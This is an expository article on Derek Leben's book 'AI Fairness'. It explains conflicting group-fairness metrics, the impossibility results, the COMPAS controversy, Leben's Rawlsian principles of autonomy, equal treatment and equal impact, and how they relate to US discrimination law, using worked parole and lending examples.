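# Derek Leben's "AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms"

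## The book and the problem of conflicting fairness measures

*AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms* is a book by the philosopher Derek Leben about what makes automated decisions fair. MIT Press published it in May 2025 as a 240-page paperback and an open-access edition on its online platform, MIT Press Direct. Leben teaches business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University's Tepper School of Business and writes for companies, regulators and philosophers.

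Derek Leben's *AI Fairness* deals with statistical models that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or early release from prison. These models learn from past records, and where the records carry historical inequalities, the models often produce worse results for already disadvantaged groups. To detect this, computer scientists have devised a range of fairness metrics, which are statistics, such as approval rates or error rates, that an auditor compares between groups to judge whether a model treats them fairly. According to the publisher's description of the book, no model can satisfy all the metrics at once in most realistic conditions. A company therefore has to decide which one is the right measure of fairness. Leben proposes making that decision with a "theory of algorithmic justice" inspired by the American political philosopher John Rawls. Its core principles include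 autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact, according to Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the book, John Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*.

### Leben's earlier work

Leben received a doctorate from Johns Hopkins in 2012 and taught at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown before moving to Carnegie Mellon. Leben's interest in Rawls goes back to *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), which considers a self-driving car that will hurt somebody, passenger or pedestrian, whatever it does. The software would estimate each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then pick the manoeuvre that a self-interested person would accept from a fair bargaining position. Leben followed Rawls in assuming that such a person would play safe and use the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best.

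Suppose swerving gives two people survival chances of 90% and 30%, while braking gives them 60% and 50%. A utilitarian, who adds up the benefits, would swerve (1.2 expected survivors against 1.1). Maximin favours braking because the lowest survival chance is then 50% rather than 30%. The philosopher Geoff Keeling published a rebuttal of the proposal, *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

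Leben's *Ethics for Robots* (2019, though libraries catalogue it under 2018) extended the method to medical machines and autonomous weapons. Leben argued there that the function of morality is to secure cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that some moral theories perform this function objectively better than others, just as some bridges stand up better than others. Leben judged Rawls's theory, with maximin as its decision rule, to be the best. Leben also warned engineers against simply training a machine on human judgments, because the machine would pick up human biases and because choosing which data matter already requires a moral theory.

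Leben (2020) turned from car crashes to group fairness in a conference paper, *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*. He asked how the successes and errors of classifiers, models that sort people into two classes such as "approve" and "reject", ought to be distributed across groups.

### Five metrics and one invented parole model

Leben's example in that paper is a model that labels 600 white and 200 black prisoners as high or low risk to assist parole decisions. "Positive" means a prediction of reoffending, so a true positive is a prisoner labeled high risk who reoffends, and a false positive is one labeled high risk who does not.

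| | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffends (true positive, TP) | 270 | 90 |
| High risk, does not reoffend (false positive, FP) | 30 | 10 |
| Low risk, reoffends (false negative, FN) | 20 | 50 |
| Low risk, does not reoffend (true negative, TN) | 280 | 50 |

Each fairness metric takes a different fraction from these counts and requires it to be the same in both groups.

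| Metric | Formula | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Positive predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 90% | 90% |
| Negative predictive parity | TN / (TN + FN) | 93% | 50% |
| False positive parity | FP / (FP + TN) | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Equal opportunity (the metric) | TP / (TP + FN) | 93% | 64% |

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. The parole model satisfies it because half of each group gets the low-risk label. Predictive parity holds when a given prediction is correct for the same share of those who receive it in each group. The model satisfies this for the high-risk label, which is correct for 90% of those who receive it in each group. A company could call the model fair on the basis of these two results.

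Leben defines the negative version of predictive parity, which concerns the low-risk label, but does not calculate it for the example. Among prisoners labeled low-risk, 93% of the white prisoners do not reoffend, compared with half of the black prisoners. A gap under at least one label was unavoidable, because the two groups get the labels in the same proportions and one group contains a higher share of reoffenders.

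The remaining metrics group people by what they actually do and compare how the model labels them. Among prisoners who would not have reoffended, the model wrongly marks 9.7% of white prisoners and 16.7% of black prisoners as high risk. The equal opportunity metric is met when the model correctly selects the same share of qualified people in each group. In this example "qualified" means dangerous, and the model correctly identifies 93% of dangerous white prisoners but only 64% of dangerous black prisoners. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues call it "equalized odds" when both of these rates match across groups.

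Leben concedes that "opportunity" is a better name where the positive label is something people want, such as a job. If an auditor treats release as the positive outcome, the same metric compares the share of peaceful prisoners in each group who are correctly labeled low-risk, 90% against 83%. This is equivalent to false positive parity when high risk is the positive label. Someone therefore has to decide which outcome counts as good before the metric can be applied.

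### Why unequal base rates force a choice

These conflicts come from the base rate, the share of a group that really has the trait the model predicts. In the parole example 48% of white prisoners reoffend and 70% of black prisoners do. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the base rate to the metrics in one equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

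Here *p* is the base rate, PPV is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend, FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the model misses. The equation follows from these definitions and requires no assumptions about how the model works. The number of false positives is FPR times the number of people who do not reoffend, and the number of true positives is (1 − FNR) times the number who do. PPV fixes the ratio between these two numbers, and rearranging gives the formula.

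In the parole example, keeping PPV at 90% in both groups requires a false positive rate of 0.10 times the true positive rate for white prisoners and 0.26 times for black prisoners. If the designers also want to identify 93% of black reoffenders, as they do with white ones, the false positive rate for black prisoners rises from 16.7% to 24%. The model then marks 72% of black prisoners as high risk, so it also loses demographic parity. If the designers instead cut the black false positive rate to the white level of 9.7%, the model identifies only 37% of black reoffenders. As long as the base rates differ and the model produces any false positives, predictive parity for the high-risk label rules out equal error rates.

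Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for models that give probabilities instead of labels. The first of their three conditions is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people who score 30% in each group are actually positive. The other two are balance conditions, which require that people who are actually positive get the same average score in both groups, and that people who are actually negative do too. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

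This follows from comparing the groups' average scores. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so in the parole case the two averages must differ by 22 points. If reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders, the group averages can differ only because the groups have different proportions of reoffenders. This difference produces the full 22-point gap only if every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

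Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal, so settling for approximate fairness helps a designer little. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends this result to violations of any size, linking them to each other through the model's errors and the differences between the groups.

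Demographic parity is harder to reconcile with the other measures, since even a perfect model would violate it by labelling 48% of white and 70% of black prisoners high risk. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, only a random classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

In theory, the conflicting measures can be reconciled if base rates can change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) lets people change their conduct in its model in response to the classifier, and proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can then coexist. This result is of little use to a parole board deciding a fixed set of cases. Returning to human judgment would not help either, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any method of assigning risk.

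### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the error rates for 7,214 defendants, counting every medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had such a score. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had low scores. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

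Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company relied on predictive parity, arguing that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own table roughly supports this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

The two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers. Chouldechova reports reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data, and with that gap, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. The imbalance persists at a stricter cutoff for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which critics had called too low. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a more serious flaw, a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset that had inflated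 the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Neither side could measure crime itself. ProPublica counted someone as a reoffender after a new arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a metric that treats recorded outcomes as the truth will include that effect.

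To show how the choice of metric affects people, Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule in which a high-risk label brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk label the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and penalties one year apart, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. A defender of COMPAS can reply that a judge should be able to treat two people with the same score alike, and that only calibration permits this. Both are serious moral arguments, and we cannot use mathematics to decide between them.

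### Matching metrics to moral principles

Leben starts from that impasse in his 2020 paper. He treats successes and errors as goods and burdens to be distributed, and asks which metric each standard theory of distribution would support.

Egalitarians want equal shares, but since they cannot have equality on every metric, they must decide whose equality counts. If designers are responsible only for what the model is meant to do, which is to classify, the relevant metrics are demographic and predictive parity, and unequal error rates are a foreseen side effect. Leben attributes this view to Northpointe and credits the company with pointing to demographic parity too. That is hard to reconcile with ProPublica's counts, in which 59% of black and 35% of white defendants had medium or high scores. An egalitarian may care instead about the people whom the model makes worse off. The auditing toolkit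 Aequitas takes this approach, comparing false positives when a model is used to assign punishments and false negatives when it is used to assign help. Leben objects that this allows unlimited inequality in benefits, such as the mistaken release of dangerous prisoners, and that the distinction between making people worse off and failing to help them may not be defensible.

Libertarians hold that each party's share should depend on what it contributes. Leben applies this to algorithms by treating a group's base rate as its contribution, so a gap in error rates is unfair only if it exceeds the existing gap in base rates. The result can depend on whether the gaps are measured as differences or ratios. In the parole example, the base rates differ by 22 percentage points and the false positive rates by only 7, which seems acceptable. But Leben's formal version compares ratios, and the ratio between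 the false positive rates (1.7 to 1) is larger than the ratio between the base rates (1.4 to 1), so the model fails.

A desert theorist would reward effort and cancel out luck. This leads to parity among people who are alike in legitimate respects, such as prisoners with the same number of prior convictions. A parent's level of education would not count, however well it predicted reoffending. Leben treats the equal opportunity metric as the broadest version of this idea, in which the only legitimate respect is actually being qualified. The standing objection is that nobody can separate effort from luck, because the capacity for hard work comes from upbringing and genes that nobody earned.

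Utilitarians and prioritarians have no direct interest in parity. Both assign a value to each outcome, but utilitarians maximise the total and prioritarians maximise the minimum. Leben stipulates values of 300 for detaining a dangerous prisoner, −200 for detaining a peaceful one, −300 for releasing a dangerous one and 100 for releasing a peaceful one. He multiplies the values for peaceful black prisoners by 1.4 to reflect the greater social harm of jailing them. Without this weight, a utilitarian would detain anyone whose risk is above one in three. The weight raises that threshold to about 41% for black prisoners. Leben does not spell out that the utilitarian is therefore, in effect, using a separate threshold for each race.

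Leben recommends none of these theories in the paper. He concludes by telling companies that any model can draw an accusation of discrimination when the trait is unequally distributed, and that the responsible course is to adopt a principle and defend it. He writes that anyone who asks whether a model is fair must expect the reply "fair according to which normative principle?" Maximin, the rule he had defended for cars and robots, appears only as the prioritarian option, and Rawls is not in the references. In *AI Fairness*, by contrast, Leben commits to one theory.

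### The parts of Rawls that the theory uses

The central device of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes this position as a fair and impartial point of view for reasoning about justice. The people in it know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences, but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life. They receive a list of the main theories of justice and choose the one that best serves their interests. Because they cannot tell which theory would favour them personally, they cannot skew the choice to their own advantage.

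Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives every person the same extensive set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second governs social and economic inequalities and has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with equal talent and willingness have equal prospects, whatever social class they were born into. The difference principle permits inequalities only when they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which is maximin applied to the design of a society.

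Basic liberties take strict priority over fair equality of opportunity, which takes strict priority over the difference principle. A policy that made the poorest citizens richer by taking away their vote would therefore be unjust, and so would one that did it by reserving the best careers for the children of the wealthy. Fair equality of opportunity also requires more than the equal opportunity metric. A firm can satisfy the metric by hiring the same share of qualified applicants from rich and poor families, even if hardly anyone from a poor family had the chance to become qualified.

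## Leben's theory of algorithmic justice

Rawls wrote for the main institutions of a society, and *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times. Leben applies the same way of thinking to a model that decides who gets a loan or a job. According to Miller, the book requires such a model to reach a "minimally acceptable level of accuracy", avoid irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity. Miller lists these demands in the same order as the principles of autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact, but does not say which principle leads to which demand. It is natural to pair them in that order, and there is a Rawlsian case for each pair.

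### The argument from the original position

Miller does not give Leben's route from Rawls to the three principles, but Rawls's own reasoning suggests one. For a bank's lending model, everyone the model might affect would meet to choose its rules. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes Rawls's choosers as neutral and mutually disinterested, so each would want good terms for themselves and have no wish to help or harm the others. They would know how lending works and that old records can reflect past discrimination, but they would not know their own race, sex, parents or income, or whether they would repay a loan.

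The choosers also need to know what they are dividing up. Rawls calls the things that anyone needs, whatever their aims in life, "primary goods". Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, interprets Rawls as requiring an equal distribution of rights and primary goods, while "secondary goods" may depend on merit and luck. Leben's example is emergency medicine, which a drunk driver who causes a crash should receive like anyone else. Rawls is less strict, since he counts income and wealth as primary goods but lets them be unequal under the difference principle. A bank cannot lend to everyone, so the choosers have to settle for rules about each person's chance of a loan.

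Suppose they can pick one of three models, and that 900 qualified applicants belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority.

| | Qualified majority applicants approved | Qualified minority applicants approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 905 |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 800 |
| Model C | 90% | 85% | 895 |

Someone who wanted to maximise the total benefit would choose model A. So would a self-interested person who assumed an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 people. Rawls's choosers can't make that assumption, because they have no basis for assigning probabilities to their place in society. They must also live with the result, so Rawls concludes that they would protect themselves against the worst position, which rules out model A and its 50% approval rate. Philosophers have long disputed whether sensible people would be so cautious.

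The same reasoning does not lead to exact equality. Model C is better than model B for both groups, but it leaves a gap between them. Rawls's rules of priority allow unequal opportunities if the inequality improves the opportunities of those who have less, so he would choose C, whereas a strict reading of "equal impact" would require B. A designer who follows Rawls should therefore try to close a gap by raising the lower rate and be suspicious of closing it by cutting the higher one.

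### Autonomy and minimum accuracy

A bank that approved loans by tossing a coin would treat all groups alike, approving about half the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones in each. A rejected applicant with a steady income and no debts would still have a complaint that didn't depend on how others had fared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such complaints non-comparative. It links them to the due process clause in American constitutional law, and complaints about being treated worse than others to the equal protection clause. It adds that some scholars might not count non-comparative complaints as matters of fairness.

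Autonomy explains why such a complaint belongs in a theory of justice. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse* discusses IMPACT, a system that public schools in Washington, D.C. used to rate teachers. Its errors may have fallen evenly on all teachers, and firing a teacher can be justified even though it does harm. But the chapter argues that a fired teacher is wronged if the firing rests on a system the teacher could not reasonably endorse. The same applies to lending. People save, pay their bills on time and forgo other things they want partly because they expect this to count later. A model that is close to random makes that planning pointless, so nobody behind the veil would agree to it.

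The demand is for a minimum level of accuracy, so a firm does not have to maximize it. Miller gives no figure for the minimum, and a single figure would be hard to defend. The hypothetical parole model in Leben's 2020 paper classifies 86% of all prisoners correctly, including 92% of the white prisoners but only 70% of the black ones. Since 70% of the black prisoners reoffend, labeling every black prisoner "high risk" would be right just as often. The overall accuracy score does not show this, so a minimum that protects each person has to be checked separately for each group and compared with what a crude guess would achieve.

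### Equal treatment and relevant attributes

Any lender has to treat applicants differently, so equal treatment depends on which differences may count. In Werbach's interview *Derek Leben* (2025), Leben says that firms must decide which features are relevant to a task and reject the irrelevant ones, even if they are predictive. To judge relevance, he asks what the system is for and what qualifies a person for the thing it hands out. He draws on the political philosophers Rawls and Michael Sandel, and holds that these judgments can be objective.

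Sandel revived Aristotle's argument that the best flutes should go to the best flute players, because flutes exist to be played well. Suppose rich people play better on average because they could afford lessons. Wealth would then predict good playing, but whoever is handing out the flutes should still ignore it and listen to the candidates play.

A bank lends money to people who are able and willing to repay it, so income, existing debts and past repayments are all relevant attributes. Miller mentions two harder cases, how long people charge their phones at night and how far their parents went in school, and presents both as questions that firms now have to answer. Phone charging seems to fail the purpose test. It may correlate with regular habits or a settled home, but it isn't part of being able or willing to repay. A lender could reply that regular habits are what make a good borrower,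 and that a late payment is also only evidence about the future. The best response is that a late payment is an instance of the conduct the bank cares about, while an uncharged phone is at most a sign of something that might affect that conduct. This is a difference of degree, and a firm would have to say where it draws the line.

Rawls gives a more direct reason to leave out parents' education. Fair equality of opportunity is meant to stop a person's class of origin from determining their prospects, and parents' education is close to a measure of class. But a charity that funds students who are the first in their family to attend university has to ask about it. Whether an attribute is relevant therefore depends on the decision, so no single list of forbidden attributes could suit every model.

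In the 2023 paper, Leben used a different test. Following Rawls and other liberal egalitarians, he held that unequal treatment is justified only by features that were plausibly under each person's control. This test and the purpose test often give the same result, but not always.

| Attribute and decision | Under the person's control? | Part of the qualification? |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, for a loan | Mostly | Yes |
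| Overnight phone charging, for a loan | Yes | No |
| Parents' education, for a loan | No | No |
| Eyesight, for a pilot's job | No | Yes |

Phone charging shows that control is not enough to make an attribute relevant. The 2023 paper allows for this, since it counts some "behavioral" attributes as irrelevant, along with group attributes such as race. Eyesight is a harder case for the control test, because people can't control it, but an airline would be reckless to ignore it when hiring pilots. A test based on purpose handles both cases better than one based on control.

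A test based on purpose has its own weakness, because people disagree about purposes. Sandel gives the example of universities. If they exist to reward academic promise, grades are the main qualification, but if they also exist to serve civic ends, a diverse class may be part of the aim. A company can avoid the test even more easily by declaring that the purpose of its lending model is profit, since every predictive feature then becomes relevant again and the test excludes nothing. Leben's test therefore depends heavily on his claim that purposes are objective. That claim also fits awkwardly with Rawls, who wanted principles that people with very different ideas of a good life could accept, and whom Sandel criticised for trying to keep justice neutral between those ideas.

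People in the original position would have a reason to exclude useful predictors, because a rule that lets any correlation count makes it hard to know how to become qualified. People might start plugging in their phones at night to improve their chances of getting a loan. But some honest borrowers have no credit history, and phone or utility records may be the only thing that could get them a loan. A chooser behind the veil might turn out to be one of them. The case for exclusion is strongest where the relevant attributes already predict well enough to meet the minimum level of accuracy.

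### Testing which attributes drive a decision

A rule against irrelevant attributes can be enforced only if someone can check whether a model relies on them. Leben's 2023 paper begins with the case of Joseph, a Californian whom Bank of America refused a credit card even though his credit score was 820 out of 850. The bank's letter cited a score from SageStream, a company whose model was a neural network trained on data that included phone, cable and utility accounts. Joseph asked how SageStream had arrived at the score and got no satisfactory answer.

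Leben argues that an explanation is valuable to someone like Joseph because it is evidence of whether the decision was fair. He looks for that evidence in counterfactuals, statements about what the model would have decided had the facts been different. Evidence of fairness can be positive, showing that a change within the applicant's control would have led to approval, or negative, showing that changing an irrelevant attribute would not have. Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence Fairness* gives late payments as an example of what a decision should depend on, and race and gender as examples of what it should not.

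In the basic test, an auditor changes only one entry in a rejected application and runs the model again. Suppose a model gives one point for every $1,000 of income and ten points for charging a phone overnight, and approves anyone with at least 55 points. An applicant who earns $48,000 and does not charge overnight scores 48 and is rejected. With an income of $55,000, the same person would be approved, which is positive evidence of fairness. But changing only the phone entry would raise the score to 58 and also bring approval, so the rejection depended on phone charging as well.

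An applicant who earns $40,000 and does not charge overnight would score 40. Changing the phone entry would raise the score to 50, but the applicant would be rejected either way. The test detects no problem here, even though the same model penalises the same habit. To judge the model rather than a single decision, an auditor has to run the test on many applicants and pay particular attention to those near the cutoff.

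Other kinds of explanation may not tell an applicant whether a higher income would have changed the result. For example, a bank might say only that income accounted for 30% of the decision against them. It might instead advise them to pay off a credit card and save more than $5,000, which could help, but Leben does not think fairness requires such advice. The classic FICO credit score gives payment history a weight of 35% and amounts owed a weight of 30%, so one can calculate the effect of a change from the weights. This isn't possible with a neural network like SageStream's, so someone has to test it with altered inputs.

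The bigger difficulty is that attributes are correlated. If an auditor changes "female" to "male" on an application but leaves a five-year career break in place, the model may give the same answer both times and still disadvantage women by penalizing the break. A deeper test would change everything in the application that would have been different if this person had been a man. That requires a theory of how sex affects careers, about which people can reasonably disagree. In the interview with Werbach, Leben prefers counterfactual tools to blunt checks on outcomes because they show whether a feature actually drives decisions. These tools work well against direct use of an attribute, but when the disadvantage comes through other attributes, auditors still need to compare results between groups, which is where equal impact applies.

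### Equal impact and the choice of metric

The book's subtitle and Miller's third demand both point to the equal opportunity metric, which compares how often each group's qualified people are correctly selected. Neither is conclusive, because Miller names no metric and "equal opportunity" might equally refer to Rawls's principle. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the metric as translating an ideal found in Rawls and other egalitarians into machine learning. Data Responsibly's *Lecture 4* (2025) denies that error rates can capture Rawls's principle, which also covers the chance to become qualified. Still, no other metric fits the rest of Leben's theory as well.

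Demographic parity fits badly with a theory that tells firms to decide on relevant attributes, because it ignores qualifications. An employer could satisfy it perfectly by hiring the ten best candidates from one group and ten at random from another group of the same size. When base rates differ, it can also force a model to pass over a qualified person in one group for an unqualified person in another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar point, that equal outcomes can violate the equal treatment of individuals. The case for demographic parity is strongest where injustice produced the gap in qualifications, because the equal opportunity metric accepts that gap as given.

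Predictive parity does take account of qualifications, but from the wrong perspective. It measures how likely approved applicants are to repay, which matters to the bank, rather than how likely good borrowers are to be approved, which matters to applicants. Suppose a bank approves 900 people from one group and 10 from another, and 90% of each repay. Predictive parity holds for the approved applicants, but if the second group contained 100 good borrowers, the bank has turned away 91 of them. People behind the veil might be any of those 91, so they would have little reason to be satisfied with the repayment rate among the ten it approved.

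The equal opportunity metric is harder to use than either of these because it requires knowing who was qualified. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the people it rejected would have. Its records therefore don't show the mistakes the metric is supposed to count, which are rejections of qualified applicants. The bank can estimate these mistakes or, at some expense, lend to a random sample of people it would otherwise reject.

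### What the theory implies for the parole model

The parole model's performance on the metric depends on what counts as the opportunity. The gap between white and black prisoners is 7 points if the opportunity is release for those who would not reoffend, and 29 points if it is correct detection of those who would reoffend.

Treating release as the opportunity suits the theory much better. The publisher describes Leben's subject as decisions about important social goods, and release is the good at stake here. Nobody in the original position would think of correct detention as an opportunity they might miss. The 36% of dangerous black prisoners whom the model labels low risk receive a favourable decision that they did not qualify for, and they have no complaint, but other people might. The low-risk label is much less reliable for black prisoners than for white ones, and the choosers behind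 the veil do not know whether they will be prisoners or victims. The larger gap therefore raises concerns about public safety and who bears the danger, even though it is not a gap in opportunity for prisoners.

If the model labelled 54 of the 60 peaceful black prisoners low risk instead of 50, the seven-point gap in release rates would close. A designer could also close it by holding about 22 more peaceful white prisoners, but that would help no one in the worse-off group, and Rawls's rule of priority does not support it.

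Releasing the four people is difficult because the high-risk group contains nine dangerous black prisoners for every peaceful one, and the model's labels do not distinguish them. Releasing 40 of them at random would free, on average, four peaceful prisoners and 36 dangerous ones. Accuracy for black prisoners would fall from 70% to 54%, below any plausible minimum. A finer risk score would allow a better selection. But if the designer relaxed the threshold for release for black prisoners only, race would decide some cases, which a counterfactual test would detect, and equal impact would conflict with equal treatment.

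Rawls settled conflicts by ranking his principles, but Miller does not report that Leben ranks his. The wording of the demands suggests that a designer could combine them by discarding models that fall below the minimum accuracy or use irrelevant attributes, then picking the remaining model that does best on equal opportunity. Sometimes no model will be left, and the parole board would then have to collect better information or decide without one. Its own judgments would have to meet the same three demands.

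## Business aims, the cost of fairness and discrimination law

A company that adopts Leben's three demands still has to make money, and a fairer model can reduce its profits. According to the publisher, Leben's book gives companies detailed recommendations and examines when the costs of fairness are acceptable. Leben also advises companies and governments through Ethical Algorithms, a consulting group he founded.

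### The steps for a firm

Before measuring any gap between groups, a firm decides which attributes are relevant to the decision and runs counterfactual tests to see whether any others still affect it. Next, as Miller describes it, the firm has to choose its fairness measurements and decide how to mitigate unfairness in a system that falls short. Finally, it has to explain its choices. In the interview with Werbach, Leben urges companies to state these openly, including how they mitigate unfairness in their models, and to be honest with customers, investors and regulators about the trade-offs.

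A lender has good reason to check whether its criteria are relevant before it turns to metrics. If it measured approval rates first, it might fix a gap by moving a threshold when the real cause was a penalty for not charging a phone overnight. It would then have two questionable rules, the penalty and the new threshold, when removing the penalty could have avoided both.

Leben tells firms to accept that everything they do in this area is controversial, and to treat ethics as navigation rather than mere compliance. This advice doesn't settle how much a firm should be willing to lose. One limit is that a firm can give up accuracy for fairness only while it stays above the minimum level of accuracy. None of the three demands mentions profit, although Miller reports that Leben acknowledges the importance of performance and efficiency.

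Rawls's rule of priority suggests a second limit, under which a loss is too large if it would leave the worse-off group with fewer loans than before, for instance because the lender closes or leaves the neighbourhood. Lower profit alone would not be a sufficient excuse.

### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It approves 90% of the good borrowers in group A. Group B has 500 good borrowers, and the lender approves 300 of them (60%), along with 50 people who will default. To approve 90% of group B's good borrowers, it would have to make 250 more loans. The 150 loans to good borrowers would earn $1,000 each, or $150,000 in total, and the 100 loans to people who default would lose $3,000 each, or $300,000 in total. The net cost would be $150,000.

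The change makes the model more accurate. It corrects 150 wrong rejections and introduces 100 wrong approvals, so the share of correct decisions in group B rises from 75% to 80%. The lender still loses money because one default wipes out the earnings from three good loans. A loan is therefore profitable only if the borrower has at least a 75% chance of repaying. The extra borrowers repay 60% of the time, so approving them is the better guess but not profitable. The trade-off in this case is between fairness and profit, though people call it a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

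Under Leben's theory, the 30-point gap among good borrowers is a failure of equal impact, and the minimum level of accuracy doesn't prevent the lender from closing it. The lender should first look for a cheap remedy. If rent records allowed it to find the same 150 good borrowers while making only 50 bad loans, the gap would close at no cost. If nothing like that works, the theory suggests accepting the $150,000 loss, provided the lender can afford to keep serving group B. A large bank could, but a credit union with an annual surplus of $100,000 might have to close, and the 300 good borrowers it already serves in group B would then have to look elsewhere.

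The credit union could approve only some of the 250 extra applicants. Suppose the safest 100 include 70 good borrowers. Approving those 100 raises group B's rate from 60% to 74% and costs $20,000. Approving the other 150, who include 80 good borrowers, costs another $130,000. Columbia University's *Dynamic Pricing and the Push for Fairness* supports stopping early, arguing that narrowing gaps serves consumers and businesses better than enforcing exact equality. It gives the example that if regulators require the same interest rates in two neighbourhoods, banks may stop lending in the riskier one.

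The 100 people who default also belong to group B, and a default can ruin their credit for years. The equal opportunity metric counts only qualified people, so it includes the 150 who gain but not these 100, who might have been better off rejected. Someone behind the veil of ignorance could turn out to be one of the 100, and would want the lender to consider that before loosening its standards.

### Five legal concepts

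American discrimination law addresses some of the same issues. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification, and a claimant does not have to prove intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well.

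A disparate-impact case over hiring has up to three stages. The worker first shows a disparity, often using the four-fifths rule. This rule of thumb, from federal guidelines of 1978, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with the needs of the business. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, meaning another practice that would meet the employer's need with a smaller disparity.

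| Legal concept | Nearest part of Leben's theory | Where the theory differs |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Equal treatment | Covers every irrelevant attribute, protected or not |
| Disparate impact | Equal impact | Looks at gaps among qualified people |
| Four-fifths rule | The choice of metric | Compares qualified people instead of all applicants, with no 20% allowance |
| Business necessity | Relevant attributes | Does not accept prediction alone as a justification |
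| Less discriminatory alternative | Mitigation | May require an alternative that costs the firm money |

The four-fifths rule is close to demographic parity because it compares selection rates among all applicants. Suppose the invented lender approves 800 of the 1,000 applicants in group A. It approves 350 of the 1,000 in group B before the change, which is 44% of group A's rate, and 600 afterwards, which is 75%. The lender would still fall short of four-fifths after giving good borrowers in both groups the same chance of approval. The rule comes from employment law, so it is only a benchmark for a lender, but an employer with the same figures would have to explain the gap.

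The law is less demanding than Leben about the costs firms must accept for fairness. Courts generally expect a less discriminatory alternative to serve the firm's legitimate needs about as well as the existing practice, so the lender could cite the $150,000 cost as a reason to refuse one. This also makes Leben's advice on openness risky, because a memo recording that the lender found a fairer model and rejected it over the cost could be strong evidence for a claimant.

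The demand for minimum accuracy has no counterpart in discrimination law, which would not stop a bank from tossing a coin for every application.

### Algorithmic affirmative action

The invented lender's most direct remedy would be to lower the threshold for group B alone. If group B is a racial group, or women, the lender would be deciding applications partly by a protected characteristic, which is disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, but the Court required a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose one.

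Miller lists algorithmic affirmative action among the book's complex issues. Its simplest form is to set separate thresholds for different groups. As with the parole model, this sacrifices equal treatment to promote equal impact.

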